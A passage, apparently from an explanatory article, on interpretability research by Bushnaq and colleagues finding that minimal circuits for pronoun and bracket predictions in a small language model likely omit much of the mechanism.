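| Other pieces chosen by an attack | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six pieces carry something like "female" from "princess" to the next position through the last attention layer. The other two respond to "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The same six give "her" after "The lady lost", so they haven't just memorised the prompt. But both sets are far more confident than the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six pieces promote the right word, but that other pieces, which suppress or support its competitors, are missing.

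The attack may make the larger set too large. Here it works on a single prompt, so the rule that it must use the same choices on many texts doesn't limit it. Some of the 150 pieces may be there only to protect the answer from finely tuned interference.

A second example shows, without relying on an attack, that the small sets are too small. In "< u , v >", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. The search without an attack kept 14 pieces, and the search with one kept 158. The larger set includes pieces that write the second attention layer's output at the position of "v". When the researchers ablated those pieces from the original model, the probability fell to 0.015. When they removed the same pieces from the 158-piece set and tested only the remaining ones, the probability stayed close to 1. Testing only whether the remaining pieces can produce the answer would therefore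 suggest that this layer's contribution is unnecessary, although the original model depends on it.

This affects more than VPD. Many circuit studies look for the smallest set of components that preserves a behaviour when everything else is removed or replaced with its average. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that such circuits probably often leave out much of the mechanism. They have tested this on a few prompts in one small model, so we don't know how often it happens elsewhere, but the bracket example shows one way it can happen.

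Even if each piece is simple, the account of the whole may be long. Many of the pieces have sensible labels, as we would expect on the few-directions view. But a small model seems to use well over a dozen pieces, and perhaps 150, to choose one pronoun or close one bracket, which fits the distributed view better. A new prompt doesn't require an entirely new explanation, since 95 of the 150 pieces for the princess prompt reappear at the same positions among the 160 for "The prince lost".

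Even a complete list of pieces wouldn't be an algorithm. The graphs that connect the pieces use gradients to estimate how strongly one piece influences another on a particular prompt. They don't specify how an MLP's nonlinear neurons combine several inputs, so nobody could compute the model's answer from a graph without running the model. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the two strongest pathways through the 150 pieces and did not attempt to explain the rest.
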